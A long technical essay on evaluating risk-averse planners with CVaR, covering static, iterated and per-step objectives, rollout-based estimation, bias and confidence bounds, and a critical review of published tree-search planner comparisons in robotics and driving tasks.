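The division by γ expresses the remaining amount in the units of the next step, whose rewards the return discounts.

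Bäuerle and Ott prove that the best policy using only the current state and the current threshold does as well as any policy that uses the full history. Two drivers at the same junction may need different actions, but only if they need different amounts to reach the threshold.

The same variable gives static CVaR a time-consistent interpretation. The planner chooses the threshold once and updates it from the rewards it receives, instead of holding α fixed and recomputing the threshold. In the delay example, the shortcut still gives a delayed planner the smallest expected shortfall, however often it recomputes using its updated threshold. Bäuerle and Ott compare this to a decision-maker with a fixed attitude to shortfalls, whose implied tail level changes during the episode.

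### The dispute over tracking a tail level

Chow and colleagues' method, which tracks a tail level instead of a threshold, can overstate the highest achievable CVaR. Hau and colleagues show this with a one-step problem.

At α = 0.5, the planner starts in one of two equally likely states. The second state always returns 10. In the first, the planner chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. A policy that takes the certain 0 returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its CVaR is 0. A policy that gambles has a CVaR of

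$$\frac{0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10}{0.5} = -14$$

The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the level-tracking method reports 4.

The error arises because the level-tracking method picks the best action separately for each reweighting, whereas a real policy has to be fixed before the reweighting is chosen. Let ζ be the probability of the first state after the reweighting. In this problem ζ is also the tail level that applies in that state. Against the safe policy, the worst reweighting sets ζ = 1, and the mean is 0. At ζ = 1 the level-tracking method picks the gamble, whose mean is 40, so that reweighting no longer looks damaging. The lowest value the method finds is 4, at ζ = 0.6. The two actions also tie there, each with a CVaR of 0 at that level, so the tie-breaking rule decides whether the resulting policy's true CVaR is 0 or −14.

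Hau and colleagues note that the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and suggest that this is why earlier work missed the problem. A similar decomposition works for maximising VaR, because it expresses VaR as a maximum over levels, and two maximisations can be swapped without changing the answer. CVaR is a minimum over reweightings, and swapping a maximum with a minimum can change the answer. They list the extension to Bayes-adaptive planning by Rigter and colleagues among the affected work. The result about splitting the reweighting between the prior and the transitions concerns a fixed policy, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

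*Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs* (Feinberg and Ding, 2022, revised March 2026) uses a game in which Nature sets the tail levels to show that the older method does compute something meaningful. The static CVaR of a fixed policy is the worst mean that Nature can impose if it knows the planner's future decisions. In the example, Nature would set ζ = 1 against the safe policy and ζ = 0.4 against the gambler. If Nature must instead play one strategy without that knowledge, its best choice is ζ = 0.6, and the value is 4.

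They call the second quantity dynamically augmented CVaR, prove that it is time-consistent, and give an algorithm for a policy that maximises it (in their notation, it minimises costs). Iterated CVaR is the special case in which the level stays fixed. The level-tracking method therefore has a legitimate purpose, but it is not to maximise static CVaR. For returns, the new quantity is at least as high as static CVaR, so a planner that reports it will tend to report a higher value than the static CVaR measured in rollouts.

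### Optimising one version and scoring another

Mismatches between the planner's objective and the test are common, and experimenters often acknowledge them. Trinh and colleagues built planners that maximise iterated CVaR but scored the chosen actions by static CVaR, which averages over the worst complete episodes, and they say that the two targets differ. They also report how far each planner's value estimate is from the best iterated value. A planner can do well on that measure and still choose an action with a poor static CVaR.

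Pariente and Indelman scored all their planners, including those that maximise expected return or iterated CVaR, on the per-step version. They computed each score from the planner's own belief, so a planner that has wrongly ruled out danger can still get a good score for a step inside a danger zone. Their counts of dangerous encounters don't depend on the planner's belief, and their extended results also include static CVaR.

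An experimenter can compute static CVaR from saved episodes for any planner, because it needs only the total reward of each episode. The per-step version also needs the recorded beliefs. Iterated CVaR is the hardest to recover because it needs the distribution of possible next outcomes at every step, which a single recorded path doesn't contain.

A mismatch can rank a risk-averse planner below one that ignores risk. Suppose each planner must choose between the two independent steps described above and a certain payment of 0.5. The two steps have an iterated CVaR of 0, so a planner that maximises iterated CVaR takes the payment. An expected-return planner takes the two steps because their mean is 1.8. On static CVaR at the same α of 0.1, the expected-return planner scores 0.9 and the risk-averse planner scores 0.5.

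## Estimating CVaR from rollouts and ranking planners

The CVaR figures for the road example come from known probabilities. Most experimenters have only a simulator and a limited number of rollouts, so they have to estimate each planner's CVaR from a sample of returns. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix α, the environments and the number of rollouts, n, before looking at any results.
2. Run every planner on the same n random seeds, so that each faces the same traffic, weather and starting positions.
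3. Sort each planner's returns from worst to best and average the lowest αn of them. If αn isn't a whole number, give the return at the edge the leftover fractional weight, as in the formula for discrete outcomes.
4. Attach an interval to each planner's CVaR.
5. Compare planners by the difference between their CVaRs, with an interval for the difference itself.

Statisticians call the result of the third step a plug-in estimate because it puts the sample in the place of the true return distribution.

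### Why the estimate is optimistic

On average, the plug-in estimate is too high. The reason lies in the formula for CVaR as a maximum over thresholds w. For any fixed w, the sample average of the expression in that formula is correct on average. But the plug-in estimate uses whichever threshold gives the highest value in the sample, and the average of these highest values can't be below the highest average:

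$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_w\Big\{w - \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w-G_i)^+\Big\}\Big] \;\ge\; \max_w\Big\{w - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w-G)^+\big]\Big\} = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)$$

Kim and Hardy (2007), in *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures*, reach the same conclusion in a different way. In their example, where returns are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bias is (1 − α)/(2(n + 1)), so doubling the number of rollouts, n, roughly halves it. Sampling error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, so it soon becomes the larger source of error.

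On the shortcut at α = 0.1, only one of ten rollouts falls in the tail, so the estimate is the worst of the ten returns. That is −50 if there was a crash and 10 if there wasn't. The estimate averages about −14, while the true CVaR is −20. With 50 rollouts the average is about −19.4. The main road's estimate is 6 in every sample, so the bias doesn't cancel when the two routes are compared, and it favours the shortcut.

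*A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* proves that no CVaR estimator is unbiased without an assumption about the shape of the distribution. CTE, or conditional tail expectation, is an actuarial name for CVaR.

### Standard errors and the number of rollouts

For a large sample, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{tail}}^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha n}$$

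where $\sigma_{\text{tail}}^2$ is the variance of the returns inside the tail. The formula comes from Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*. The first term is the usual error of an average, here an average of αn returns. As they explain in *Summary of "Variance of the CTE Estimator"* (2008), the second term arises because the sample also has to determine where the tail begins.

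The shortcut's tail at α = 0.1 is half crashes and half ordinary trips, so its variance is 900. VaR is 30 points above CVaR, which makes the second term 0.9 × 900 = 810. With 500 rollouts, the variance of the CVaR estimate is (900 + 810)/(500 × 0.1) = 34.2, and its standard error is about 5.8. The mean return from the same rollouts has a standard error of 0.58. Reducing the standard error of CVaR to 1 would take about 17,100 rollouts, compared with 171 for the mean.

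The factor of ten between the two standard errors depends on the distribution of returns. If returns are normally distributed, the standard error of CVaR at α = 0.1 is only about 1.9 times that of the mean. The shortcut's CVaR is much harder to estimate because all the information about its tail comes from counting a rare event.

El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2011), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, use an equivalent form of the variance that is easier to program. Let v be the sample VaR and give each rollout the score

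$$h_i = v - \frac{(v - G_i)^+}{\alpha}$$

The average of these scores is the sample CVaR, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. On the shortcut, an ordinary trip scores 10 and a crash scores −590.

The formula can fail when returns are discrete. At α = 0.05, crashes exactly fill the shortcut's tail, so VaR and CVaR are both −50 and the formula gives a standard error of zero. If a sample of 500 trips has fewer than 25 crashes, ordinary trips enter the tail and raise the estimate, but extra crashes can't lower it below −50. The estimates therefore average about −45, with a standard deviation of nearly 7. Moving α slightly away from the crash rate, or counting crashes directly, avoids the problem.

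Ranking two planners often takes far fewer rollouts than measuring either one precisely. The main road leads by 26 points at α = 0.1, which is more than four standard errors with 500 rollouts. With 50 rollouts, a single crash puts the shortcut behind. But the sample has a 7.7 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 50) of containing no crash, and then the shortcut scores 10 and looks better than the main road.

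### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap is the most common way to put a confidence interval around a sample CVaR. A program draws n returns at random from the n observed ones, with replacement, and computes the CVaR of the new sample. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. The method doesn't require a formula for the return distribution or a limit on how bad a return can be.

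The bootstrap requires a sample that contains the relevant disasters at roughly the right rate. If 50 trips on the shortcut include no crash, every resample also consists of 50 ordinary trips, so the interval runs from 10 to 10. Its zero width is misleading because the sample doesn't reflect the risk of a crash.

Kim and Hardy also use the bootstrap to correct the optimistic bias. They double the original estimate and subtract the average of the bootstrap estimates. They prove that for CVaR this moves the estimate in the right direction, but warn that it also adds variability. For example, if one of ten trips on the shortcut is a crash, the sample CVaR at α = 0.1 is −50 and the bootstrap average is about −29, so the corrected estimate is about −71, well below the worst return that can occur. With samples this small, it is better to run more rollouts. With large samples, the bias is usually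 much smaller than the sampling error, as Manistre and Hancock note, and can be ignored.

### Distribution-free bounds

Other methods give limits that hold with a stated probability for any finite number of rollouts, whatever the shape of the distribution. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived limits of this kind, and Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, rewrote them in a more readable form. If m is the lowest possible return, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

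$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) \ge \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,m, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The hat marks a sample estimate. In effect, the bound allows for the sample having missed a share ε of all outcomes, each with the worst possible return.

The bound is uninformative until ε is smaller than α. At 95 per cent confidence, this requires 150 rollouts for α = 0.1 and about 15,000 for α = 0.01.

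The bound also needs a known value for m. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) explains that without some such assumption, a tiny probability of an arbitrarily bad return could break any claimed limit on CVaR, and no sample could rule it out. VaR doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on how bad the tail is. If the reward has no natural limit, the paper suggests clipping it at each step. The guarantee then covers the clipped return, which may leave out some of the loss the test was meant to measure.

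For returns, the lower limit on CVaR depends on the lowest possible return but not on the highest. The two ends of the range are easy to confuse. In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (2020), Thomas corrected a passage in the original paper that gave the wrong end.

An earlier bound, published by Brown in 2007, requires both ends of the range and a continuous distribution, so it doesn't strictly apply to the shortcut. Its lower limit on CVaR is the sample estimate minus

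$$(M-m)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}}$$

where M is the highest possible return. This margin grows with 1/√α as the tail shrinks, while the margin in the newer bound grows with 1/α. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) accordingly calls the newer bound's dependence on α suboptimal, though very sharp in practice. Thomas and Learned-Miller found theirs significantly tighter in most of their experiments.

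If returns have no lower limit, we can instead make an assumption about how quickly extreme returns become rare. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) assumes that they become rare at least as fast as in a normal or exponential distribution. *Concentration of risk measures* (Bhat and Prashanth, 2019) gives a two-sided bound that also covers unbounded returns.

When one kind of disaster dominates the tail, it is often better to bound its probability and convert the result into CVaR. Vincent and colleagues use the binomial distribution to find the highest failure probability compatible with the observed count. For 25 crashes in 500 trips this is about 0.069, which gives a CVaR of about −31.5 at α = 0.1. The table compares the lower limits that four methods give for the shortcut, each at a nominal confidence of 95 per cent, when exactly one rollout in twenty is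 a crash.

| Method | What it assumes besides independent rollouts | Limit with 500 rollouts | Limit with 17,100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | A sample large enough for the normal approximation | −29.6 | −21.6 |
| Bootstrap | A sample that resembles the true distribution, disasters included | −29.6 | −21.6 |
| Crash count | Known payoffs and only two outcomes | −31.5 | −21.7 |
| Distribution-free | A known lowest return | −50 | −25.6 |

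With 500 rollouts, the distribution-free lower limit on CVaR is just the worst possible return. A limit based on the crash count is much tighter, and it also works when the sample contains no crashes, where the bootstrap fails. Zero crashes in 50 trips is compatible with a crash probability of up to 5.8 per cent, and so with a CVaR as low as −25.

All four methods treat the rollouts as independent. If ten maps are sampled from a larger collection, fifty rollouts on each are not 500 independent trials, and the bootstrap should resample whole maps. The intervals also cover only sampling error within the simulator, so they don't account for crashes the simulator can't produce.

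### Comparing planners on the same seeds

Running planners on the same seeds removes shared randomness from the comparison. For example, the two roads return 7 and 6 and then meet the same stretch of traffic. If both planners face the same traffic on each seed, their sample CVaRs differ by exactly 1, however few the rollouts. With separate seeds and normally distributed delays with a standard deviation of 5, each planner would need about 740 rollouts before that difference reached two standard errors.

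To get an interval for the difference between the planners, the experimenter should bootstrap by resampling seeds, keeping both planners' returns for each seed together. Alternatively, the experimenter can subtract one planner's score $h_i$ from the other's on each seed and compute the standard error of those differences.

Subtracting the raw returns first and then taking the CVaR of the differences would be a mistake. The main road's return minus the shortcut's is −4 on an ordinary trip and 56 when the shortcut has a crash. At α = 0.1 the CVaR of this difference is −4, even though the main road's CVaR is 26 points higher. The worst tenth of the differences all come from ordinary trips, so they leave out the crashes in the shortcut's tail.

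Using the same seed doesn't guarantee that two planners face the same conditions. If a simulator draws all its random numbers from one sequence, planners that act differently use those numbers for different events, and after a few steps they no longer face the same traffic. Giving each source of randomness its own sequence prevents this, and planners that search at random need their own sequence too. Pairing also can't help when the two returns have no random variation in common to remove, as with the shortcut and a main road that always returns 6.

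### Sampling disasters more often

Importance sampling makes rare events more common in the simulator and then reduces their weight in the estimate. Hancock and Manistre explored using it to improve CVaR estimates for a given sample size. *Large Sample Behavior of the CTE and VaR Estimators under Importance Sampling* (Ahn and Shyamalkumar, 2011) studies how the resulting estimates behave in large samples.

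Suppose the simulator is changed so that half of all trips on the shortcut end in a crash, instead of one in twenty. Each simulated crash then counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 of a rollout, and each ordinary trip as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Reaching a standard error of 1 now takes about 900 rollouts instead of 17,100.

For samples of a planner's belief, Pariente and Indelman use a weighted estimator that rescales the weights to add up to 1. Applying it to the shortcut would raise the required number from 900 to about 3,250, because the ordinary trips would then add noise to the estimated crash rate.

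The method requires access to the simulator's probabilities and some idea of which disasters can happen. In a long episode, each rollout's weight is a product of many ratios, so a few rollouts with very large weights can dominate the estimate. A change that makes one planner crash more often may have no effect on another that fails in a different way. Ordinary rollouts are a useful check because they may reveal failures that nobody thought to make more common.

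### What happens when CVaR is the target

Choosing the planner or policy with the highest sample CVaR makes the optimistic bias worse, because the winner is likely to be one whose sample missed some disasters. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 settings of a planner, all of which lead to the shortcut, and runs 50 rollouts of each with separate seeds. There is an 80 per cent chance that at least one setting shows no crash. If one does, the experimenter would pick it and record a CVaR of 10 when the true value is −20.

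In *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009) measured this effect in financial portfolios. They simulated monthly returns on five assets, found the portfolio with the best sample CVaR, and then computed its CVaR under the model that had produced the data. They repeated this 50 times for each sample size. With normally distributed returns and 50 months of data, the chosen portfolios had sample CVaRs between −3.80 and −1.65 per cent a month. Their true CVaRs were between −7.23 and −4.65 per cent, so even the worst sample CVaR was better than the best true CVaR. With 400 months of data, the sample CVaRs were between −4.97 and −3.77 per cent and the true CVaRs were between −5.62 and −4.64 per cent.

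The sample CVaRs of portfolios picked at random were only slightly optimistic, so most of the gap came from the optimisation. Portfolios chosen to minimise variance had more reliable CVaRs, ranging from −5.60 to −4.65 per cent with 50 months of data, than portfolios chosen for CVaR. This comparison favours variance because, under a normal distribution, variance carries the relevant information about the tail. In a market with rare and very large losses, the portfolios chosen for CVaR became more consistent than those chosen for variance as the amount of data grew.

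The finding matters most for a CVaR-optimal planner that learns from rollouts. The CVaR estimated at the end of training will tend to be higher than the planner's true CVaR, so an experimenter shouldn't use that estimate as the ceiling for the comparison. A robust planner doesn't maximise a sample CVaR, but it can have the same problem if someone tunes the size of its ambiguity set to get a good score.

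The remedy is to tune on one set of seeds and test on another. All planners can share the test seeds, as long as none was tuned on them. Picking the best of several planners on the test seeds brings back the selection problem in a milder form. Vincent and colleagues show that bounds valid for one policy need a correction when they are used to pick the best of several, and note that earlier work had overlooked this. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of planners, so with ten planners and an overall rate of 0.05, each planner's bound is computed at an error rate of 0.005.

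A planner can also account for estimation error while it optimises. El Karoui and colleagues rule out portfolios whose estimated mean or CVaR has a high sampling variance. In their simulations, this brought the results closer to the true optimum on average and made them less variable.

### Faster evaluation with a simpler model

Rollouts can be slow, especially when a planner has to update a belief at every step. To speed up evaluation, Pariente and Indelman run the rollouts in a simplified model and calculate bounds on the CVaR in the original one. They use the same kind of bound as before, but ε now also includes the largest difference between the two models' cumulative return distributions, so model error weakens the bound in the same way as sampling error.

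In experiments, they replaced a complicated sensor model with a single normal distribution. Computing the bounds became about 21 times faster in LightDark, 9 times in LaserTag and 8 times in Push, where a robot has to move an object. For a neural-network policy in LightDark, it became about 5 times faster. In every task, the bounds separated a safe sequence of actions from a dangerous one.

The guarantee behind that separation is weaker than it looks. The estimated difference between the models was 0.20 to 0.24 in Push, 0.36 to 0.38 in LightDark and 0.52 to 0.53 in LaserTag. Once the difference reaches α, the limits reduce to the lowest and highest possible returns. This happened in LaserTag at α = 0.5, and at α = 0.1 it would happen in all three tasks. In that case, Pariente and Indelman use the lowest and highest returns in the sample instead. These still separated the two paths, but with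 a difference of 0.52 the theorem guarantees that each limit holds with a probability of only about 0.46. The method is good for quickly discarding clearly dangerous actions, but for the small values of α common in planner comparisons, the final ranking should come from rollouts in the original model.

### What to report

Another researcher should be able to check the ranking and recompute it at a different level. That takes five things:

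- **Mean return**, with its standard error, for every planner.
- **CVaR at several levels**, including the one that the experimenter chose in advance to decide the ranking. The report should give α as the size of the lower tail and state whether the CVaR is static, iterated or per-step.
- **Intervals** for each CVaR and for the differences between planners, with the method, the number of rollouts and the number of returns in the tail.
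- **Counts of named disasters**, such as crashes, falls or missed deadlines. These don't depend on the penalty the designer gave to each, and even a count of zero puts an upper limit on the probability of a disaster.
- **The full return distribution**, as a plot of the sorted returns and a file with the return for every planner and seed. With the file, readers can compute CVaR at any level and repeat the paired comparison. If it also lists the disasters in each episode, they can change the penalty for a crash and see whether the order of the planners survives.

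## What published comparisons have found

In September 2026, Pariente and Indelman published a comparison that reports both the mean return and the static CVaR of every planner, so readers can weigh any loss in mean return against any gain in the tail. They tested three versions each of PFT-DPW and POMCPOW, two tree-search methods for problems where the planner can't observe the state. The standard version maximises expected return, the iterated version maximises iterated CVaR, and the per-step version applies CVaR to the immediate reward over the planner's belief. Each of the six planners ran 500 episodes in each of four tasks, with α = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95.

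Pariente and Indelman describe no difference between the model the planners searched and the environment they were tested in, so the standard planners seem to have had the true model. These planners still approximated their beliefs with 200 particles and had only 4 seconds for each move. None of the six planners had an ambiguity set, so the study shows how much worse an expected-return planner does in the tail than risk-averse planners, but not how it compares with robust ones.

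Every task contains a danger whose cost is itself a gamble:

- **LightDark:** a robot crosses a small area with obstacles, and hitting one costs 400 with probability 0.1.
- **Push:** a robot pushes an object to a goal past an obstacle, and a collision costs 50 with probability 0.1.
- **LaserTag:** a robot chases a target, and a step in a danger zone returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1.
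- **PacMan:** the player avoids two ghosts and sometimes slips, and meeting a ghost costs 100 with probability 0.2.

Each cell below gives the mean return, then the static CVaR.

| Task | Search method | Standard | Iterated | Per-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | PFT-DPW | −96.1, −463.4 | −49.1, −290.5 | −30.1, −186.1 |
| LightDark | POMCPOW | −104.1, −451.9 | −21.1, −76.6 | −23.3, −86.2 |
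| Push | PFT-DPW | −13.6, −51.8 | −17.6, −62.5 | −15.2, −33.3 |
| Push | POMCPOW | −12.2, −44.9 | −12.5, −33.1 | −13.9, −22.4 |
| LaserTag | PFT-DPW | −13.3, −67.3 | −6.2, −60.8 | −6.3, −20.3 |
| LaserTag | POMCPOW | −1.0, −83.2 | −5.5, −11.4 | −4.3, −11.5 |
| PacMan | PFT-DPW | −5.2, −43.0 | −7.7, −48.9 | −14.3, −42.7 |
| PacMan | POMCPOW | −9.6, −67.6 | −6.3, −41.6 | −14.5, −45.5 |

POMCPOW in LaserTag is the clearest example of two objectives producing different results. The standard version, which gains nothing on average by going around the danger zones, spent about four steps per episode in them, while the per-step version spent almost none. Outside the worst tenth of episodes, the average return, calculated from the mean and the CVaR, was about 8.1 for the standard version and −3.5 for the per-step version. The standard version's average was nearly 12 points higher there, probably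 because it collected the rewards of 10 in the danger zones, but it was about 72 points lower in the worst tenth.

### When the baseline also has the lower mean

In LightDark, standard POMCPOW does worse than the per-step version on mean return as well as on CVaR, so its objective of maximising expected return can't fully explain the gap.

Obstacle hits account for most of the difference in means. Each hit subtracts 40 points on average, and the standard version hit 2.28 obstacles per episode while the per-step version hit 0.45. The extra hits subtracted about 73 points before discounting, out of a gap of 81.

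Tuning every planner for the per-step score may be part of the reason. Pariente and Indelman tried 50 settings for each planner in each task and judged each setting on only 10 episodes. After tuning, the standard version of POMCPOW searched up to 15 steps ahead in LightDark, 11 in LaserTag and 10 in Push, while the per-step version searched up to 2, 3 and 2. Every move had the same time limit, so a deeper search had less time for each branch. The experiment therefore changed search depth as well as the cost formula, though the per-step method only needs to change the formula.

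Search depth doesn't fully explain the results either. The standard and per-step versions of PFT-DPW both searched two steps ahead in LightDark, yet the standard version had a much lower mean. Their exploration settings differed by a factor of about 15.

Comparing the means of the standard and per-step versions, which can help diagnose a low score, gives mixed results across the eight pairs. In all four Push and PacMan pairs, the standard version has the higher mean by more than the margins of error. In LaserTag, the standard version of POMCPOW also has the higher mean, but the difference is within the margin of error. In the remaining three pairs, both in LightDark and PFT-DPW in LaserTag, the per-step version has the higher mean. This is the reverse of the expected order and suggests a problem with the search or its settings.

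Even a correct order within a pair doesn't prove that the search is good. The standard versions of PFT-DPW and POMCPOW have the same objective, but they averaged −5.2 and −9.6 respectively in PacMan. This puts POMCPOW at least 4 points short of the best mean in that task, well outside the margins of error.

### Which planner had the best tail

In Pariente and Indelman's results, each per-step planner has a better static CVaR than the standard version of the same search method in all eight pairs, though the difference for PFT-DPW in PacMan is only 0.3. The results do not support their broader claim that the per-step planners have the best static CVaR in every task.

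The iterated version of POMCPOW has the best static CVaR in LightDark, LaserTag and PacMan. In PacMan, the standard version of PFT-DPW (−43.0) also scores higher than the per-step version of POMCPOW (−45.5). A per-step planner comes first only in Push.

Some of these exceptions are too small to mean much. Pariente and Indelman give no intervals for static CVaR because the variance is high, and each figure is an average over just 50 episodes. In LightDark, the iterated version of POMCPOW leads the per-step version by 9.6 points, but one additional penalty of 400 in the tail would move the average by up to 8 points. In LaserTag, the iterated version leads by 0.1. It seems fair to call both results ties, though that still doesn't show the per-step planner doing better.

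The per-step method had its least favourable trade-off in PacMan. With PFT-DPW, it raised CVaR by 0.3 but lowered mean return by 9.1 points. It also reduced ghost collisions from 0.73 to 0.53 per episode. The iterated version of POMCPOW had the best CVaR in the task, and its mean of −6.3 was within the margin of error of the best mean. On these figures, a planner can improve CVaR in PacMan without lowering mean return much.

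The results in LaserTag don't depend much on the choice of α, at least on the per-step score. Pariente and Indelman reran PFT-DPW at six values of α, with 300 episodes at each. The standard version's score fell from −14.6 at α = 1 to −167.1 at α = 0.01, while the per-step version stayed near −20 at every value up to 0.5. The number of particles had a larger effect in LightDark. The per-step version of PFT-DPW scored −145 with 200 particles in the main experiment and −498 with 100, still ahead of the standard version's −913 with 100.

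### Safer robots that don't finish the job

In Push, the per-step version of POMCPOW halved the average loss in the worst tenth of episodes, from 44.9 to 22.4, but it reached the goal in only 33 per cent of episodes, against 64 per cent for the standard version. The same change to PFT-DPW lowered the goal rate from 68 to 27 per cent.

The route to the goal passes close to the obstacle. At α = 0.1, a one-in-ten chance of a collision gets the same per-step score as a certain collision, so the robot takes a detour or abandons the push. Collisions fell by about 40 per cent.

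Pariente and Indelman attribute the lower goal rate to the user's choice of α and expect intermediate levels of α to give intermediate results. That is plausible, but they varied α only in LightDark and LaserTag, so nobody has shown how much a larger α would raise the goal rate.

Mean return fell by only 1.6 points with PFT-DPW and 1.7 with POMCPOW, because the robot gained roughly as much from having fewer collisions as it lost by not reaching the goal. With the per-step planner, the robot failed to reach the goal two times out of three. The mean and the CVaR alone don't reveal this, since the CVaR improved greatly while the mean fell only slightly. If the robot has to reach the goal, the iterated version of POMCPOW looks like the better choice, with a goal rate of 71 per cent, a mean of −12.5 and a CVaR of −33.1.

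### Five tasks with a tempting gamble

In their October 2026 paper, Trinh and colleagues chose five tasks so that the action with the best mean return would differ from the one with the best CVaR. The planners can observe the state. Three standard tree-search planners (UCT, MaxUCT and PowerUCT) store a single value for each action and use it to try to maximise expected return. Two new planners, CATSO and PATSO, store an approximate distribution of returns for each action and try to maximise iterated CVaR. CATSO sorts the returns into bins, and PATSO keeps a weighted sample of them.

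All five planners, including the baselines, search using a simulator of the task itself, so they have the true model. Trinh and colleagues leave learned models to future work. Each planner ran with 50 random seeds and 200 evaluation rollouts per seed. The table gives static CVaR, followed by the average number of disasters in 200 rollouts. A disaster is a failed treasure hunt, a very costly stretch of road, a fall, a bankruptcy or a severe penalty from a guard.

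| Task | α | Standard planners | CATSO | PATSO | Disasters: standard, CATSO, PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Treasure | 0.25 | −10.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 120, 0, 0 |
| Autonomous Vehicle | 0.05 | −31.7 to −31.6 | −31.4 | −28.2 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Risky Shortcut | 0.05 | −14.6 to −13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8, 0, 0 |
| Betting Game | 0.25 | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 | 22, 2, 8 |
| Guarded Maze | 0.25 | −0.14 to −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 61, 1, 0 |

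Risky Treasure is the clearest example of a correct expected-return planner with a low CVaR. The safe action returns 2. The risky action leads to a treasure worth 500 with probability 0.4 and a loss of 10 otherwise, with an option to turn back after a hint. Always going ahead has a mean return of 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 10 = 194. The standard planners failed in about 120 of 200 rollouts, as expected if they always went ahead. Their CVaR was 12 points below the safe action's, but their mean return was about 192 points higher. At any tail level above about 0.61, their CVaR would also be higher than the safe action's.

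Risky Shortcut and Guarded Maze work in a similar way. In Risky Shortcut, wind blew the standard planners off a cliff in about 4 per cent of rollouts. This lowers the mean return by roughly one point, which a route two steps shorter would more than recover. In Guarded Maze, the guard's reward ranges from −60 to 60 and is apparently centred on zero. If so, the guard adds nothing to the mean, like the danger zones in LaserTag, and the short path has a higher average return because it takes fewer steps. The published scores for this task are fractions of a point even though each step subtracts 1, so Trinh and colleagues must have rescaled the returns.

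The Autonomous Vehicle task doesn't match its description. Trinh and colleagues describe highways as roads that usually have a low cost and rarely an extreme one, but their cost table gives a highway section a cost of 10 with probability 0.4. The average cost of a highway section is 4.8, compared with 3.4 for a street and 4 for a lane, where the cost is fixed. An expected-return planner would therefore have no reason to use a highway unless it made the route much shorter. The standard planners had about 3 disasters in 200 trips, which suggests that they rarely used highways, since a trip with just one highway section would count as a disaster 40% of the time.

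A choice between streets and lanes would fit the scores better. Over the seven moves the task allows, taking only streets gives a mean return of −23.8 and a CVaR of −31.1 at α = 0.05. Taking only lanes always returns −28, so its CVaR is also −28. These CVaRs are close to the standard planners' −31.7 and PATSO's −28.2, respectively. If the standard planners took streets and PATSO took lanes, the two objectives do favour different routes here, but because of ordinary variation in street traffic rather than rare crashes.

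CATSO did no better than the standard planners on either CVaR or disasters in this task. It estimated the best iterated value more accurately than PATSO, with an error of 1.4 against 5.1, but had a lower static CVaR. In the Betting Game, PATSO had the more accurate estimate but the lower static CVaR.

Even CATSO scored well short of the best policy in the Betting Game, where a player can always bet zero, keep the starting money and get a return of 0. The standard planners' figures are puzzling. PowerUCT's CVaR was −16.000 with a standard deviation of zero across seeds, so all 50 rollouts in each tail must have lost 16. Yet on average, fewer than 23 of those 50 ended in bankruptcy. Either the rest lost exactly 16 without going broke, or the two figures come from different rollouts.

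Trinh and colleagues tuned the tail level separately for each task, choosing from 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25. Since they also evaluated at the chosen level, the tuning changed the score itself. This makes no difference in Risky Treasure, because failures have a probability of 0.6 and so fill the tail at all four levels. It matters a lot in Risky Shortcut, where falls make up about 80 per cent of the standard planners' tail at α = 0.05. At α = 0.25 they would make up only 16 per cent, and most of the gap would disappear.

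The full results also don't include mean returns. Trinh and colleagues describe the standard planners as competitive on expected return, but readers can check this only by working through each task's payoffs.

### A limit on the tail in traffic

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, constrain tail risk instead of optimising it. Their planner, CVaR-MCTS, maximises mean reward among the policies whose total cost has a CVaR below a chosen limit. It applies a penalty weight to tail cost, which rises while the estimated CVaR exceeds the remaining allowance and falls otherwise. A second planner, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin to each estimate to cover errors in the estimated distribution. The margin shrinks as the search visits a state more often. In effect, W-MCTS has a small ambiguity set around each distribution, so it is both robust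 and risk-averse.

The first test used a grid with hazard cells that each had a cost of 1. Standard tree search often crossed the hazards and never brought its tail cost below the limit, while both new planners did so within 2,000 episodes. But hazard costs were separate from the reward, and standard tree search optimised only the reward. An expected-return planner that includes rare losses in its average may still accept them if the expected gain is large enough, but this baseline didn't count the losses at all. The result is therefore weak evidence about how maximising expected return differs from limiting tail cost.

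The main tests used a driving simulator with four settings: a highway, a roundabout, an intersection and a racetrack. Each planner ran 30 times in each setting. The reward depended on speed and staying in lane, and the cost depended on crashes and other penalties. In the highway results below, the last column is the average over the worst tenth of costs, so lower is better.

| Planner | Mean reward | Mean cost | Tail cost |
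|---|---|---|---|
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 |
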